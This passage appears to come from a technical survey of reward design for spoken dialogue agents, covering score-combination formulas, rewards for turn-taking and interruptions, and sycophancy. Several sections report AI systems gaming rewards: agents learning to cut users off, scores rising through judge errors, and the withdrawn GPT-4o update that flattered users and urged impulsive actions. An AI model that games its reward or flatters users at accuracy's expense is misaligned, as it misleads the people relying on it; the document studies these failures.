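The second row of the table combines the results of separately trained agents, each measured on the quality it was trained for.

| Training | Content score | UTMOS | Word error rate | Emotion rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
| Only the pairs for that quality | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
| Content, sound quality and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0% | not reported |
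| All four sets | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

Each set of pairs improved the measure it targeted. Training on all four sets kept the gain in content and most of the gain in sound, and it reduced word errors more than the intelligibility pairs did alone. But the emotion rank was worse than before training, even though 21,600 of the pairs were meant to improve it.

For each reply, the team ranked five systems by how closely their emotion matched the human's, then averaged the ranks. The five averages must add up to 15, so one system can move up only if others move down. Moshi came last almost every time, with an average of 4.92, which leaves an average of 2.52 for the other four. The agent trained on all four sets ranked worse than that, and worse than a simpler agent that averaged 2.81. Ranks don't show how large the differences in emotion were, and listeners might not notice them.

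No human listeners rated any of these agents. UTMOS and emotion2vec scores were used both to select the training pairs and to measure the results, so some of the gains may come from exploiting errors in those scores. The content judges for training and testing were two sizes of the same text model. The word error rates are also lower than they would be for a single attempt, because the agent speaks each reply ten times and keeps the version that Whisper transcribes most accurately. Each result comes from a single training run.

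### Why emotion may have lost

Arora and colleagues suggest that the content judge favoured safe, generic replies, which leave little room for emotion. In one of their two examples, a user starts to describe a problem with going into teaching. The human responder asks which grade the user taught, while the trained agent says "Yeah, I think that's true."

This is plausible, since a bland sentence is likely to be spoken blandly. But two examples can't show how often it happened, and the untrained agent's reply to the teacher rambled and engaged with the problem no better. The emotion rank of the agent trained only on content would help check this explanation, but the paper doesn't report it.

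The pairs for sound quality and intelligibility could also be responsible, because they train the speech itself and outnumber the emotion pairs by more than four to one. Content pairs train only the text, so they can affect emotion only indirectly. Earlier experiments give reason to suspect both kinds of sound pair. A transcription reward flattened the Korean synthesiser's voice, and UTMOS scores had almost no relation to how human a conversation sounded. If the cleanest of ten recordings is often the least expressive, most of the voice training favoured less emotional speech.

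A simple experiment could separate the two explanations. The original agent and the fully trained one would speak the same written replies, and listeners would compare the emotion in their voices. If the trained agent still sounded flatter, the voice pairs would be the likely cause. If the difference disappeared, the cause would be the wording.

Clarity and emotion don't have to conflict this badly. In *HPRO*, the synthesiser with the full set of rewards was the most expressive of those compared, and its word error rate was 4.02%, only 0.22 percentage points above the version with no emotion reward.

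### Formulas for combining scores

Suppose a judge scores each answer's content $c$ and voice $v$ from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Answer A gets 4 for both, while answer B gets 5 for content and 2 for voice.

**Weighted sum.** The usual method is

$$R = w\,c + (1-w)\,v$$

With weights of 0.5 for content and 0.5 for voice, A scores 4.0 and B scores 3.5. With 0.8 for content and 0.2 for voice, A still scores 4.0, but B scores 4.4. B overtakes A when the content weight $w$ passes two-thirds. A designer can therefore estimate the right weight by playing people real answers like these and asking which they prefer. If most of them choose A, $w$ should be below two-thirds.

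Chen and colleagues used an equally weighted sum to choose DPO pairs, and discarded pairs whose totals differed by less than 0.5. Wang, Liu and colleagues also used a weighted sum in EchoChat. The main weakness of a weighted sum is that a very good score for one quality can offset a very bad score for another.

**Minimum threshold.** A threshold rules out that kind of trade:

$$R = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } v \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

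With $t = 3$, B gets no reward, however good its content is. Ren and colleagues set the reward for their role-play synthesiser to zero if the character error rate exceeded a limit, so it got no reward for what they call "expressive gibberish". Below the limit, the reward was the style score minus a penalty for errors.

A threshold suits qualities that only need to be good enough. But when an answer scores near the threshold, a small error by the judge can take away its whole reward, and if every answer in a group fails, the agent learns nothing from that group. The designer should set the threshold low enough that the starting agent passes fairly often.

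**Product.** Multiplying the scores gives

$$R = c \times v$$

so A gets 16 and B gets 10. An extra point for voice adds 5 to the reward when the content score is 5, but only 1 when it is 1. The agent therefore gains little by delivering a wrong answer beautifully. The harmonic mean in the Korean synthesiser's reward works in a similar way. The drawback is that a mistake by the voice judge also changes how much good content is worth.

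**Separate datasets.** Pooling the pairs, as Arora and colleagues did, amounts to minimising

$$L = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,L_k$$

where $L_k$ is the average DPO loss on set $k$, $n_k$ is the number of pairs in it, and $N$ is the total. The scores don't need a common scale, because each one only ranks replies within its own set. The sizes of the sets act as weights instead, so emotion had a weight of 0.13 and intelligibility had 0.37. The designer can change these weights by sampling some sets more often.

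This method never ranks A against B overall. The content pairs favour B's text, and the voice pairs compare different readings of one text. The conflict between content and voice appears only during training, when all the pairs affect the same parameters. The paper acknowledges that pooling the sets of pairs doesn't model trade-offs between them.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *FlowTTS-GRPO*, used GRPO to train a speech synthesiser with three scores, which measured speaker similarity, transcription accuracy and predicted sound quality. The synthesiser improved faster when they adjusted the scores to the same spread and added them than when they assigned each training prompt at random to one score.

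### Equal weights, unequal influence

That adjustment matters because GRPO uses only the differences between answers to one prompt. If the voice scores hardly vary, they hardly affect which answers GRPO favours. When the two scores are uncorrelated, content supplies this share of the variance in the weighted sum:

$$\text{share} = \frac{w^2\sigma_c^2}{w^2\sigma_c^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_v^2}$$

Here $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the variances of the content and voice scores among answers to the same prompt. People's ratings of VITA-Audio had variances of 1.066 and 0.387. With equal weights,

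$$\text{share} = \frac{0.25 \times 1.066}{0.25 \times 1.066 + 0.25 \times 0.387} \approx 0.73$$

With equal weights, content accounts for about 73% of the variation that GRPO acts on. With weights of 0.8 for content and 0.2 for voice, it accounts for 98%, so a designer who chose those weights to make voice count for a fifth of the reward would give it almost no influence. Equal influence would require weights of about 0.38 for content and 0.62 for voice.

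The right correction depends on both the agent and the judge. For Kimi-Audio, whose delivery varied more, equal weights give content a share of 64%. A judge's scores may also be more or less spread out than people's. The designer should therefore calculate the variances from the judge's own scores for several answers per prompt.

Correlated scores complicate the sum because they share some of their variation. *CorrGRPO* (2026) works out how these correlations affect the size of GRPO's updates. It shows that a score with a large numerical scale can dominate the adjustment, and proposes a correction that removes the effect of scale from the correlations.

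### Normalising each score separately

Wang, Tian and colleagues equalised the spread by dividing each score by its standard deviation across the whole batch:

$$R = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(r_k)}$$

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise within each group of answers instead. For answer $i$,

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of score $k$ in the group. A final step rescales the advantages over the batch, so that adding more scores doesn't make the updates larger.

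Suppose two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail checks. If one answer passes a single check and the other passes neither, ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. It gives the same advantages if the better answer passes both checks. In that case, GDPO gives +2 and −2 before the final rescaling, so the agent learns more from the larger difference.

*GDPO* tested the method only on text. In five runs that trained a small model to use software tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The model produced the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

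The paper also suggests that GDPO can learn from groups in which all the totals are equal. GDPO can't do this in the paper's example, where two answers pass only the first check and a third passes only the second. Each answer's normalised scores on the two checks are exact opposites, so they cancel when the checks have equal weight.

Normalising within the group also discards the size of the gaps between answers. If A and B are the only answers in a group, B's one-point lead in content and A's two-point lead in voice become equally large. If the two scores are weighted equally, the answers then tie, although A had the higher plain sum. For the same reason, trivial differences in voice scores can have as much influence as real differences in content.

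*Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) limits this problem with a floor on the standard deviation. Its reward adds a score for accuracy and speaker similarity to a score for realism. It divides the realism score by the group's standard deviation or by 0.3, whichever is larger. If the standard deviation is 0.1, realism gets a third of the influence it would have without the floor. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation has a similar effect.

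### Has separate normalisation helped speech?

Several teams used it on speech in 2026, but few tested whether it helped. Li and colleagues normalised speaker similarity and pauses separately in M5-TTS, with weights of 1 and 0.5. Two teams have trained full-duplex agents with GDPO itself:

- Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SteerDuplex*, combined scores for timing, continuing to speak and the quality of the transcript. They had also written criteria for vocal style, but left them out of the main agent's reward.
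- Zheng, Züfle and colleagues (2026), in *SteerablePlex*, combined six scores. One measured whether the agent followed an instruction, one measured whether the conversation stayed natural, and four measured turn-taking.

Neither agent's reward included emotion, and neither team trained the same agent with ordinary GRPO for comparison.

The most direct evidence is that Lin and colleagues' speaking agent gained little from normalising the scores separately until each score was also used to train only its own tokens. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) offers a possible reason. GDPO still adds the normalised scores together before updating the model, so it is still a form of weighting and doesn't remove conflicts between the scores.

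When scores apply to the same tokens, as clarity and emotion do, normalising each score separately is a sensible way to give the weights the effect the designer intended. There is no good evidence yet that this would have prevented the loss of emotion in Arora and colleagues' experiment.

### Easy scores and conflicting scores

Even well-scaled weights can fail if one score is much easier to raise than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded a mathematics model for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model quickly learned to be brief, but its accuracy fell at first. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, while lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

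Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

In speech, a high score for clean sound may be easier to earn than one for fitting emotion. If so, a designer could reward sound quality only when the emotion suits the situation. Ren and colleagues reversed the order, rewarding style only when the speech was intelligible enough. Either approach needs a reliable judge of the quality used as the condition. If the emotion judge performs close to chance, the agent will lose its reward for clean sound at random.

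Sometimes scores conflict because of how they are measured. *FlexiVoice* (2026) describes a synthesiser that had to express an emotion while keeping a particular person's voice. The speaker-similarity score reflected pitch and emotion as well as identity, so expressive readings scored lower. Training with this score left performance largely unchanged or made it worse. The synthesiser improved significantly when the team switched to speaker verification, a looser test of whether two recordings have the same speaker.

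Dropping a score is a riskier way to avoid a conflict between scores. In small side experiments, Tyagi and colleagues trained versions of their agent on one kind of score each and sampled 96 replies from each version. The version trained on a transcript score gave 47 empty replies, and the versions trained on vocal style and on sound quality gave 41 each. A version trained on a combination of scores gave only four.

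Tyagi and colleagues point out that a combined reward can still fail to preserve a quality that usually doesn't vary between replies. If all the replies are equally clear, for example, the clarity score can counteract a push towards more dramatic speech only after some replies have become harder to understand.

Before training, the designer can check for such problems by sampling eight replies to each of about 100 prompts and calculating how much each score varies and how the scores correlate within prompts. If the replies with the best emotion scores tend to have the worst clarity scores, changing the weights will mostly raise one score while lowering the other. The designer should then listen to some of those replies to check whether they are unclear or the recogniser handles expressive speech badly.

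## Rewarding timing, interruptions and signs of listening

A full-duplex agent has to decide when to start speaking, when to stop and when to say only "mm-hm". Scores for clarity, sound quality and emotion don't cover these decisions, because they describe how a reply sounds once it has begun.

### The events to score

*Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) defines these events from a record of who is speaking at each moment. (Largely the same team wrote *WavAlign*.) A pause is a silence within one person's turn, and a gap is a silence between one person's turn and the other's. An overlap is a stretch when both people speak. If the first speaker then falls silent, the other person has interrupted successfully. If the first speaker carries on, the other person has either failed to interrupt or given a backchannel, which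 is a short sign of listening such as "uh-huh".

| What the user does | What the agent should usually do | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in mid-sentence | Stay silent | Starts its reply |
| Finishes speaking | Reply promptly | Leaves an awkward silence |
| Talks at length | Murmur "mm-hm" now and then | Takes over, or gives no sign of listening |
| Says "mm-hm" while the agent talks | Carry on | Stops talking |
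| Interrupts the agent | Stop, then answer the new point | Talks over the user |

An agent should sometimes keep talking when someone speaks over it. *DuplexAct* (2026), a test of full-duplex agents, includes cases of this kind in which the user briefly speaks to someone else in the room or a stranger talks in the background. When the user does interrupt, they may be asking for more detail or correcting a mistake, and the agent's next words have to take that into account. Chen and colleagues call it "interruption amnesia" when an agent loses track of the conversation after an interruption.

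### Why one rule can't fit every silence

A silence is a pause if the same speaker continues and a gap if the other speaker takes over. When the user falls silent, the agent has to guess which it is from the wording, the intonation and the situation.

The right length of silence before a reply varies too. Half a second can feel slow when two people are trading jokes, but after "the scan found something", a reply that fast may sound rude, and the user may have paused only to gather the strength to go on. Someone reading out a card number pauses after every few digits and wants no reply until the end.

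An agent should sometimes interrupt the user. *FLEXI* (2025), another benchmark, includes emergencies that call for this. Open-source agents interrupted more often than commercial ones, but mostly because they were bad at taking turns, so a reward that counted interruptions would have rewarded them for poor turn-taking.

Users also differ in when they want an agent to speak and whether they want it to signal that it is listening. *Instruct-FD* (2026) gives agents instructions such as to wait until the user has fully finished and not to use backchannels. In one example, Moshi murmured and interrupted anyway, while PersonaPlex, a version of Moshi that accepts written instructions, waited. Rewarding every well-placed "mm-hm" would teach an agent to backchannel even when the user has asked it not to.

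### ORISE and hand-written timing rules

Chen, Hu and colleagues introduced ORISE in *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Language Models for Conversational Interactions* (2025). It rewards timing with hand-written rules based on audio cues, such as when each side is speaking, so nobody has to label the conversations. Training uses REINFORCE, an older relative of GRPO that makes sampled behaviour more likely in proportion to its reward. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues write in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) that ORISE improves the balance between stopping for interruptions and talking through backchannels in noisy surroundings.

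Later teams raised two objections to the reward. Chen, Ji and colleagues object that rules of this kind ignore meaning, so a quick reply on the wrong subject could receive the full reward. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, object that ORISE gives one score to a whole sampled sequence, so if the agent handles an interruption well but later cuts the user off, the later mistake also lowers the reward for handling the interruption.

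### What a reward for speed alone would teach

Speed is the easiest part of timing to measure, but rewarding it alone is dangerous. As a hypothetical example, suppose the reward is minus the number of seconds between the user's last word and the agent's first, with a maximum of zero. Suppose also that the user pauses once in mid-sentence in 40% of turns, always for less than 0.8 seconds.

An eager agent starts speaking 0.2 seconds into any silence. In the 60% of turns without a pause, it scores −0.2. In the 40% with a pause, it cuts the user off but scores a perfect 0, because it is already talking when the user's turn ends. Its average score is −0.12. A patient agent that waits 0.8 seconds never cuts the user off but averages −0.8.

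GRPO would reinforce the interruptions. Suppose the agent samples four replies to a user turn that contains a pause. One starts during the pause, and the others start 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 seconds after the user finishes. The reply that cuts the user off gets the highest advantage, +1.24.

The reward also needs a penalty $p$ for speaking during a pause. With it, the eager agent averages $-0.12 - 0.4p$, so waiting earns a higher average reward once $p$ is greater than 1.7. With a penalty of 1.7, the interrupting reply's advantage drops to −1.60, and the reply that starts 0.2 seconds after the user finishes has the highest advantage, +1.07. An agent can do well on both terms only by learning to tell a pause from the end of a turn.

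An experiment by Ohashi and colleagues comes close to testing this. They trained Moshi with a separate reward for each kind of event, then repeated the training with one kind left out.

| Version of Moshi | Pauses in which it takes over | Delay after the user finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53% | 0.16 s |
| All rewards | 42% | 0.12 s |
| Without the pause reward | 74% | 0.05 s |
| Without the turn-taking reward | 29% | 0.30 s |

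Without the pause reward, the agent answered faster than any other version and cut people off more often than it had before training. This happened even though the other rewards stayed in place, including one that treats taking over from a talking user as an error, so a reward for speed alone might do even more harm. A content judge would not have exposed the problem, since GPT-4o rated the agent's replies to interruptions 3.58 out of 5 with the pause reward and 3.66 without it.

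### One reward for each event

The full method takes short segments from recorded conversations between two people. The agent hears one speaker's side and generates the other, and the reward depends on the kind of segment:

- **Pause.** The agent gets the reward only if it stays silent, apart from very short sounds.
- **End of turn.** The reward is higher the sooner the agent replies.
- **Backchannel.** The score is an F1 score that compares the agent's murmurs with the moments when the human listener murmured. Longer utterances count as errors.
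- **Interruption.** The reward is higher the sooner the agent responds once the user has finished interrupting.

For the two speed rewards, a text model also scores the reply's relevance and naturalness from the transcripts. The team normalises the speed and content scores separately before adding them, as GDPO does. Without the content score, GPT-4o's rating of replies to interruptions fell from 3.58 to 3.05.

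GRPO trains only the text tokens. In Moshi and PersonaPlex this is enough to change the timing, because the padding in the text stream determines when the agent is silent.

Training on Fisher, a collection of telephone calls between strangers, cut Moshi's delay after interruptions from 1.38 to 0.46 seconds. Moshi also responded to 97% of finished turns, up from 74%. PersonaPlex, which started out better, took over in 36% of pauses, down from 44%. These gains are useful, but both agents still took over in more than a third of pauses, and no people rated the conversations.

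The training also affected safety. On safety tasks in live conversations with an automated partner, PersonaPlex's score fell from 3.26 to 3.00 after training on Fisher, but was 3.28 after training on a more varied set of conversations. Ohashi and colleagues suspect that the friendly, cooperative style of the Fisher telephone calls made the agent less likely to refuse. Designers should therefore repeat the safety tests even if they change only the timing reward.

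### When a penalty for interrupting is not enough

Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRin*, included interruptions in their reward from the start:

$$R = R_{\text{int}} \times R_{\text{re}}$$

Here $R_{\text{int}}$ is the share of the agent's utterances that overlap the user's speech by no more than one second, and $R_{\text{re}}$ is the share that begin within one second of the user's last speech. The team trained Moshi on 43 hours of natural conversation.

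After ordinary GRPO on this reward, Moshi took over in 70% of pauses from real conversations, up from 50%, and its replies degenerated into repetitions such as "you know what you know". During training, the total reward rose while the interruption score fell. This can happen because the reward is a product of scores. For example, if $R_{\text{int}}$ drops from 0.8 to 0.7 while $R_{\text{re}}$ climbs from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward rises from 0.40 to 0.56.

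Other settings may have contributed. The team sampled only two answers per prompt, so after GRPO's scaling a small difference in timing counted as much as a large one. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, so the wording could drift.

*ASPIRin* reduces the repetition by treating every word as the same action, "speak", and padding as the other action, "stay silent". GRPO trains only the choice between the two, so it doesn't favor one word over another. The trained agent took over in 49% of pauses. Of its three-word sequences, 2.9% were repeats, compared with 7.2% under ordinary GRPO.

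The improvement over the original Moshi was small, though. The delay after interruptions fell from 1.16 to 0.99 seconds, but the delay after ordinary turns rose from 0.16 to 0.27 seconds. Changing the test setup had a much larger effect. Moshi tends to speak first, and adding three seconds of silence before the user speaks gives it time to do so. That alone cut takeovers during pauses from 98% to 50%. Fixes like this are worth looking for before designing a reward.

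### Scoring a few seconds at a time

Li and colleagues keep the full vocabulary but train only on short windows around the moments when a human speaker started talking, murmured or gave way. Each window gets its own score, which solves much of the credit-assignment problem they saw in ORISE:

$$R = \lambda_{\text{on}}R_{\text{on}} + \lambda_{\text{bc}}R_{\text{bc}} + \lambda_{\text{off}}R_{\text{off}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}}R_{\text{reg}}$$

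The four parts cover starting a turn, backchannels, yielding after an interruption, and a list of undesirable patterns. The first three apply only in windows that contain the relevant event. For starting a turn,

$$R_{\text{on}} = \exp\left(-\frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the time between the agent's start and the human's start in the recording, and $\sigma$ sets the tolerance, which can differ for early and late starts. With $\sigma = 0.3$ seconds, a start that is 0.3 seconds off earns 0.61, and one that is 0.6 seconds off earns 0.14.

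Matching the timing of a recording handles varying silences better than a fixed limit does. If the person in the recording waited two seconds after bad news, the agent gets the highest reward for waiting two seconds too. But as with other reference recordings, an equally considerate alternative can score badly. In this example, a reply after one second would lose almost the whole reward.

As written, the backchannel part of the reward gives full marks if any of the agent's speech falls within the interval where the human murmured, so a long speech that covers the interval earns as much as a quiet "mm-hm". The list of undesirable patterns has to penalize such speeches. Li and colleagues report better turn-taking, backchannels and handling of interruptions, with reasoning and instruction-following largely preserved.

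### Preferences from conversations with users

Users' conversations with an agent can show what they dislike about it, unlike rules or recordings of two people talking. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) built more than 150,000 preference pairs from raw spoken conversations between users and an agent. A language model judged transcripts to produce the preferences, which cover both what the agent said and differences in the timing of the context. The team used these pairs to fine-tune a full-duplex agent offline, meaning the agent didn't generate new conversations during training.

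The trained agent was more factual, safer and better suited to the context. Wu and colleagues then deployed it and had people evaluate longer conversations. They concluded that natural speech requires carefully balancing the dynamics of conversation, which is consistent with the trade-off between speed and patience that Ohashi and colleagues later measured.

This data is useful because it covers real user requests, but it is probably less informative about fine timing. A plain transcript doesn't show whether the agent answered after 0.2 or 0.9 seconds, and Chen, Ji and colleagues criticise this kind of preference training for ignoring such differences.

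### One preference for many short blocks

Preference pairs are hard to use with some full-duplex agents because these agents produce a reply in two-second blocks, listening to the user in between. A person can say which of two complete replies is better, but can't sensibly judge a block that contains only the first two seconds of a sentence.

*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* avoids having to score the blocks. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, so its log-probability is a sum:

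$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{b} \log \pi_\theta(y_b \mid x_{<b},\, y_{<b})$$

where $y_b$ is block $b$ of the reply, and $x_{<b}$ and $y_{<b}$ are what the user and the agent have said before it. The sum goes into the ordinary DPO loss in place of the log-probability of a complete reply.

Suppose each reply has three blocks. Since training began, the log-probabilities of the preferred reply's blocks have changed by +0.6, +0.9 and −0.2, a total of +1.3. The log-probabilities of the rejected reply's blocks have changed by −0.3, −1.0 and 0, a total of −1.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.26, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.57.

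Each block's probability depends only on what the agent had heard by then, so judgments made with hindsight train the agent to make decisions without knowing what comes next. But DPO applies the same weight to every block. If a reply lost only because it began too early, DPO penalizes its fourth block as much as its first.

The full-duplex agent improved modestly in a single training run. A text model's rating of its content rose from 5.95 to 6.00 out of 10, a third of the gain Arora and colleagues got with their turn-by-turn agent. Its overlap with the wording of human replies improved more clearly, from 19.8 to 23.1.

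The experiment doesn't show whether the method can improve timing. None of the four sets of preference pairs compared early replies with late ones, and the team joined each turn's blocks together before measuring quality. In principle, two replies with the same words but different starting times would work as a pair, because the model also assigns probabilities to the blocks of silence at the start of a late reply.

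### A judge of content and timing

The Dual-Axis model from Chen, Ji and colleagues judges meaning and timing together. It receives the user and the agent as two separate audio tracks. It writes one analysis of whether the agent's words make sense and another of whether its timing was right, then gives a single score of 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise.

The training data consists mostly of 6,361 synthetic conversations, about 146 hours, in which the team could set the length of every silence and overlap. The team added 100 recordings of people talking to each other and 289 of people talking to commercial agents. They first trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to find events and their times in the audio. They then used SFT on analyses that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from transcripts with exact timings, and finished with GRPO.

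| Judge | Synthetic conversations | People talking to each other | People talking to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Axis model | 98.5% | 86.8% | 77.3% |
| Dual-Axis model without real training data | 97.5% | 83.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 92.5% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7% | 66.0% | 61.4% |

The last column matters most for training an agent, but its test set has only 44 conversations. The Dual-Axis model leads GPT-4o there by four conversations. The real recordings make a larger difference, nine conversations, which suggests that a judge of timing trained only on synthetic speech may do little better than chance with real users.

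General-purpose audio models can miss errors that seem obvious. In one example, the agent interrupted the user, but Gemini 2.5 Pro described the transition as "immediate and natural" and GPT-4o found no notable interruptions.

Chen and colleagues have not yet used their model as a reward. Its single score would discard much of the information in the two analyses, since a well-timed reply with a wrong fact gets the same 0 as a reply that fails on both content and timing. It would also often give every reply in a group the same score, and the agent learns nothing from such groups under GRPO. If an agent behaves acceptably 90% of the time, all four replies in a group will score 1 about 66% of the time. As a next step, the team suggests scoring content and timing separately, which would also let a designer weight them.

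StepFun trained the real-time version of StepAudio 2.5 with a general reward model, but the user ratings mentioned earlier don't isolate the reward's effect on timing.

### Users who can't react

Most of these methods train on recordings, and a recorded user keeps talking whatever the agent does. *CharDuplex* (2026) points out that different replies should lead the user to say different things. A real user who is cut off may stop, repeat the sentence or hang up. A reward based on recordings can measure the overlap but not these consequences, so the designer should also test the agent in live conversation. Ohashi and colleagues tested Moshi with an automated partner, and its turn-taking score in everyday conversations rose from 3.28 to 3.44 with the better of their two training sets.

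The choice of measurements matters as much in testing as in training, because a single number can be misleading. *FLEXI* found that Moshi's delays were short largely because it started speaking before the user had finished. With the newer training method described in *HiPLEX* (2026), PersonaPlex took over in fewer pauses than it did with GRPO, but it also took fewer of the turns it was offered and responded more slowly after interruptions. In figures cited by Ohashi and colleagues, an agent called dGSLM responded to 98% of finished turns, with an average delay of 0.35 seconds, but it also took over in 94% of pauses.

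## When a reward for pleasant speech teaches agreement or dependence

An agent that falsely tells a frightened user that coughing will stop a heart attack would still score well on timing, clarity and emotion if it answered at the right moment in a clear, gentle voice. People might also rate the reply highly, because agreement and reassurance are pleasant to hear. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it flatters users or endorses their views at the expense of accuracy.

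### How a rating becomes a habit

Suppose a user states a false belief and raters score the agent's possible replies. A reply that agrees pleases them by an extra $b$ points. Raters who notice the falsehood take off $c$ points, and a share $d$ of them notice. The agreeing reply scores higher on average when

$$b > d\,c$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $c = 2$, agreement scores higher on average if fewer than a quarter of the raters notice. If a fifth notice, the gap is only 0.1 points, but a reward model that learns these averages will reproduce it on prompt after prompt, and GRPO can magnify it.

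Raters may want more reassurance for a user who sounds sad. If that raises $b$ to 1, agreement earns the higher reward as long as fewer than half of the raters notice the error. An agent that recognises sadness could then learn to agree mainly with sad users, and an accuracy score averaged over all users would hardly change.

Dependence could develop in a similar way if the reward includes how long people talk or how often they come back. An intimate reply may bring a lonely user back the next day whether or not the conversation helped them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social reward hacking" for exploiting human social cues, for example through sycophancy or mirroring, to raise preference ratings.

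### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the reward may have contributed.

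OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights affect how the models behave. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift towards them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

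Before the release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's behavioural tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. But OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, so this one relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. If users enjoyed being agreed with, both the reward and the A/B results would have gone up. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-deployment test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users liked it.

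The episode is good evidence that a model can please users in a trial while becoming more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward caused this, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison with that reward removed. OpenAI also didn't discuss voice in its account.

The worry about spoken agents depends on three claims: that warmth and accuracy conflict in text models, that the conflict carries over to speech, and that reinforcement learning on voice rewards causes it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

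### Warmth and accuracy in text models

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and facts. They then trained five text models on the warm answers using SFT, without a reward.

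They tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were, in percentage points.

| What the user's message contains | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
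| The question and deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Anger and happiness didn't change the gap significantly. (The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than the average increase on any of the four tests, which ran from 4.9 to 8.6 points.)

An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes some of the warm answers. One model was asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. Its reply contained an apology for an earlier mix-up and the words "You're absolutely right", then wrongly named John Swinney, who took over when Alex Salmond resigned.

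The team ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. According to the earlier version, the team made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any mistakes that GPT-4o added while making the answers warmer would therefore probably have reached the cold models too, so they are unlikely to explain the result.

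The first claim is therefore well supported, in the sense that training a text model to be warm can make it less accurate. This doesn't mean that warmth always reduces accuracy. The rewriting instructions asked for reassurance and for validation of the user's feelings, neither of which a voice needs in order to sound warm. Validating a feeling may easily lead to validating the belief that comes with it.

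### Does the conflict carry over to speech?

Speech seems to make models easier to mislead. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) asked audio models multiple-choice questions, then pressured them with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or a suggested wrong answer. In one comparison, they presented mathematics and ethics questions, and the user's remarks, in text or synthetic speech. The table gives averages for three models.

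| Question | User's misleading remark | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 14.1% |
| Text | Speech | 18.4% |
| Speech | Text | 18.5% |
| Speech | Speech | 41.5% |

The increase is large, but sycophancy may not explain all of it. The measure counts any change of answer, even to one the user never suggested. When the user's remark was a valid correction, the models switched to the right answer 31% of the time in the all-text setting and 23% of the time in the all-speech setting. If speech simply made them more agreeable, that figure should have risen. Perhaps they also had more trouble keeping track of a spoken question. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The team varied the speed of the user's remarks but not the user's emotion, and faster speech made the models slightly easier to mislead, with many exceptions.

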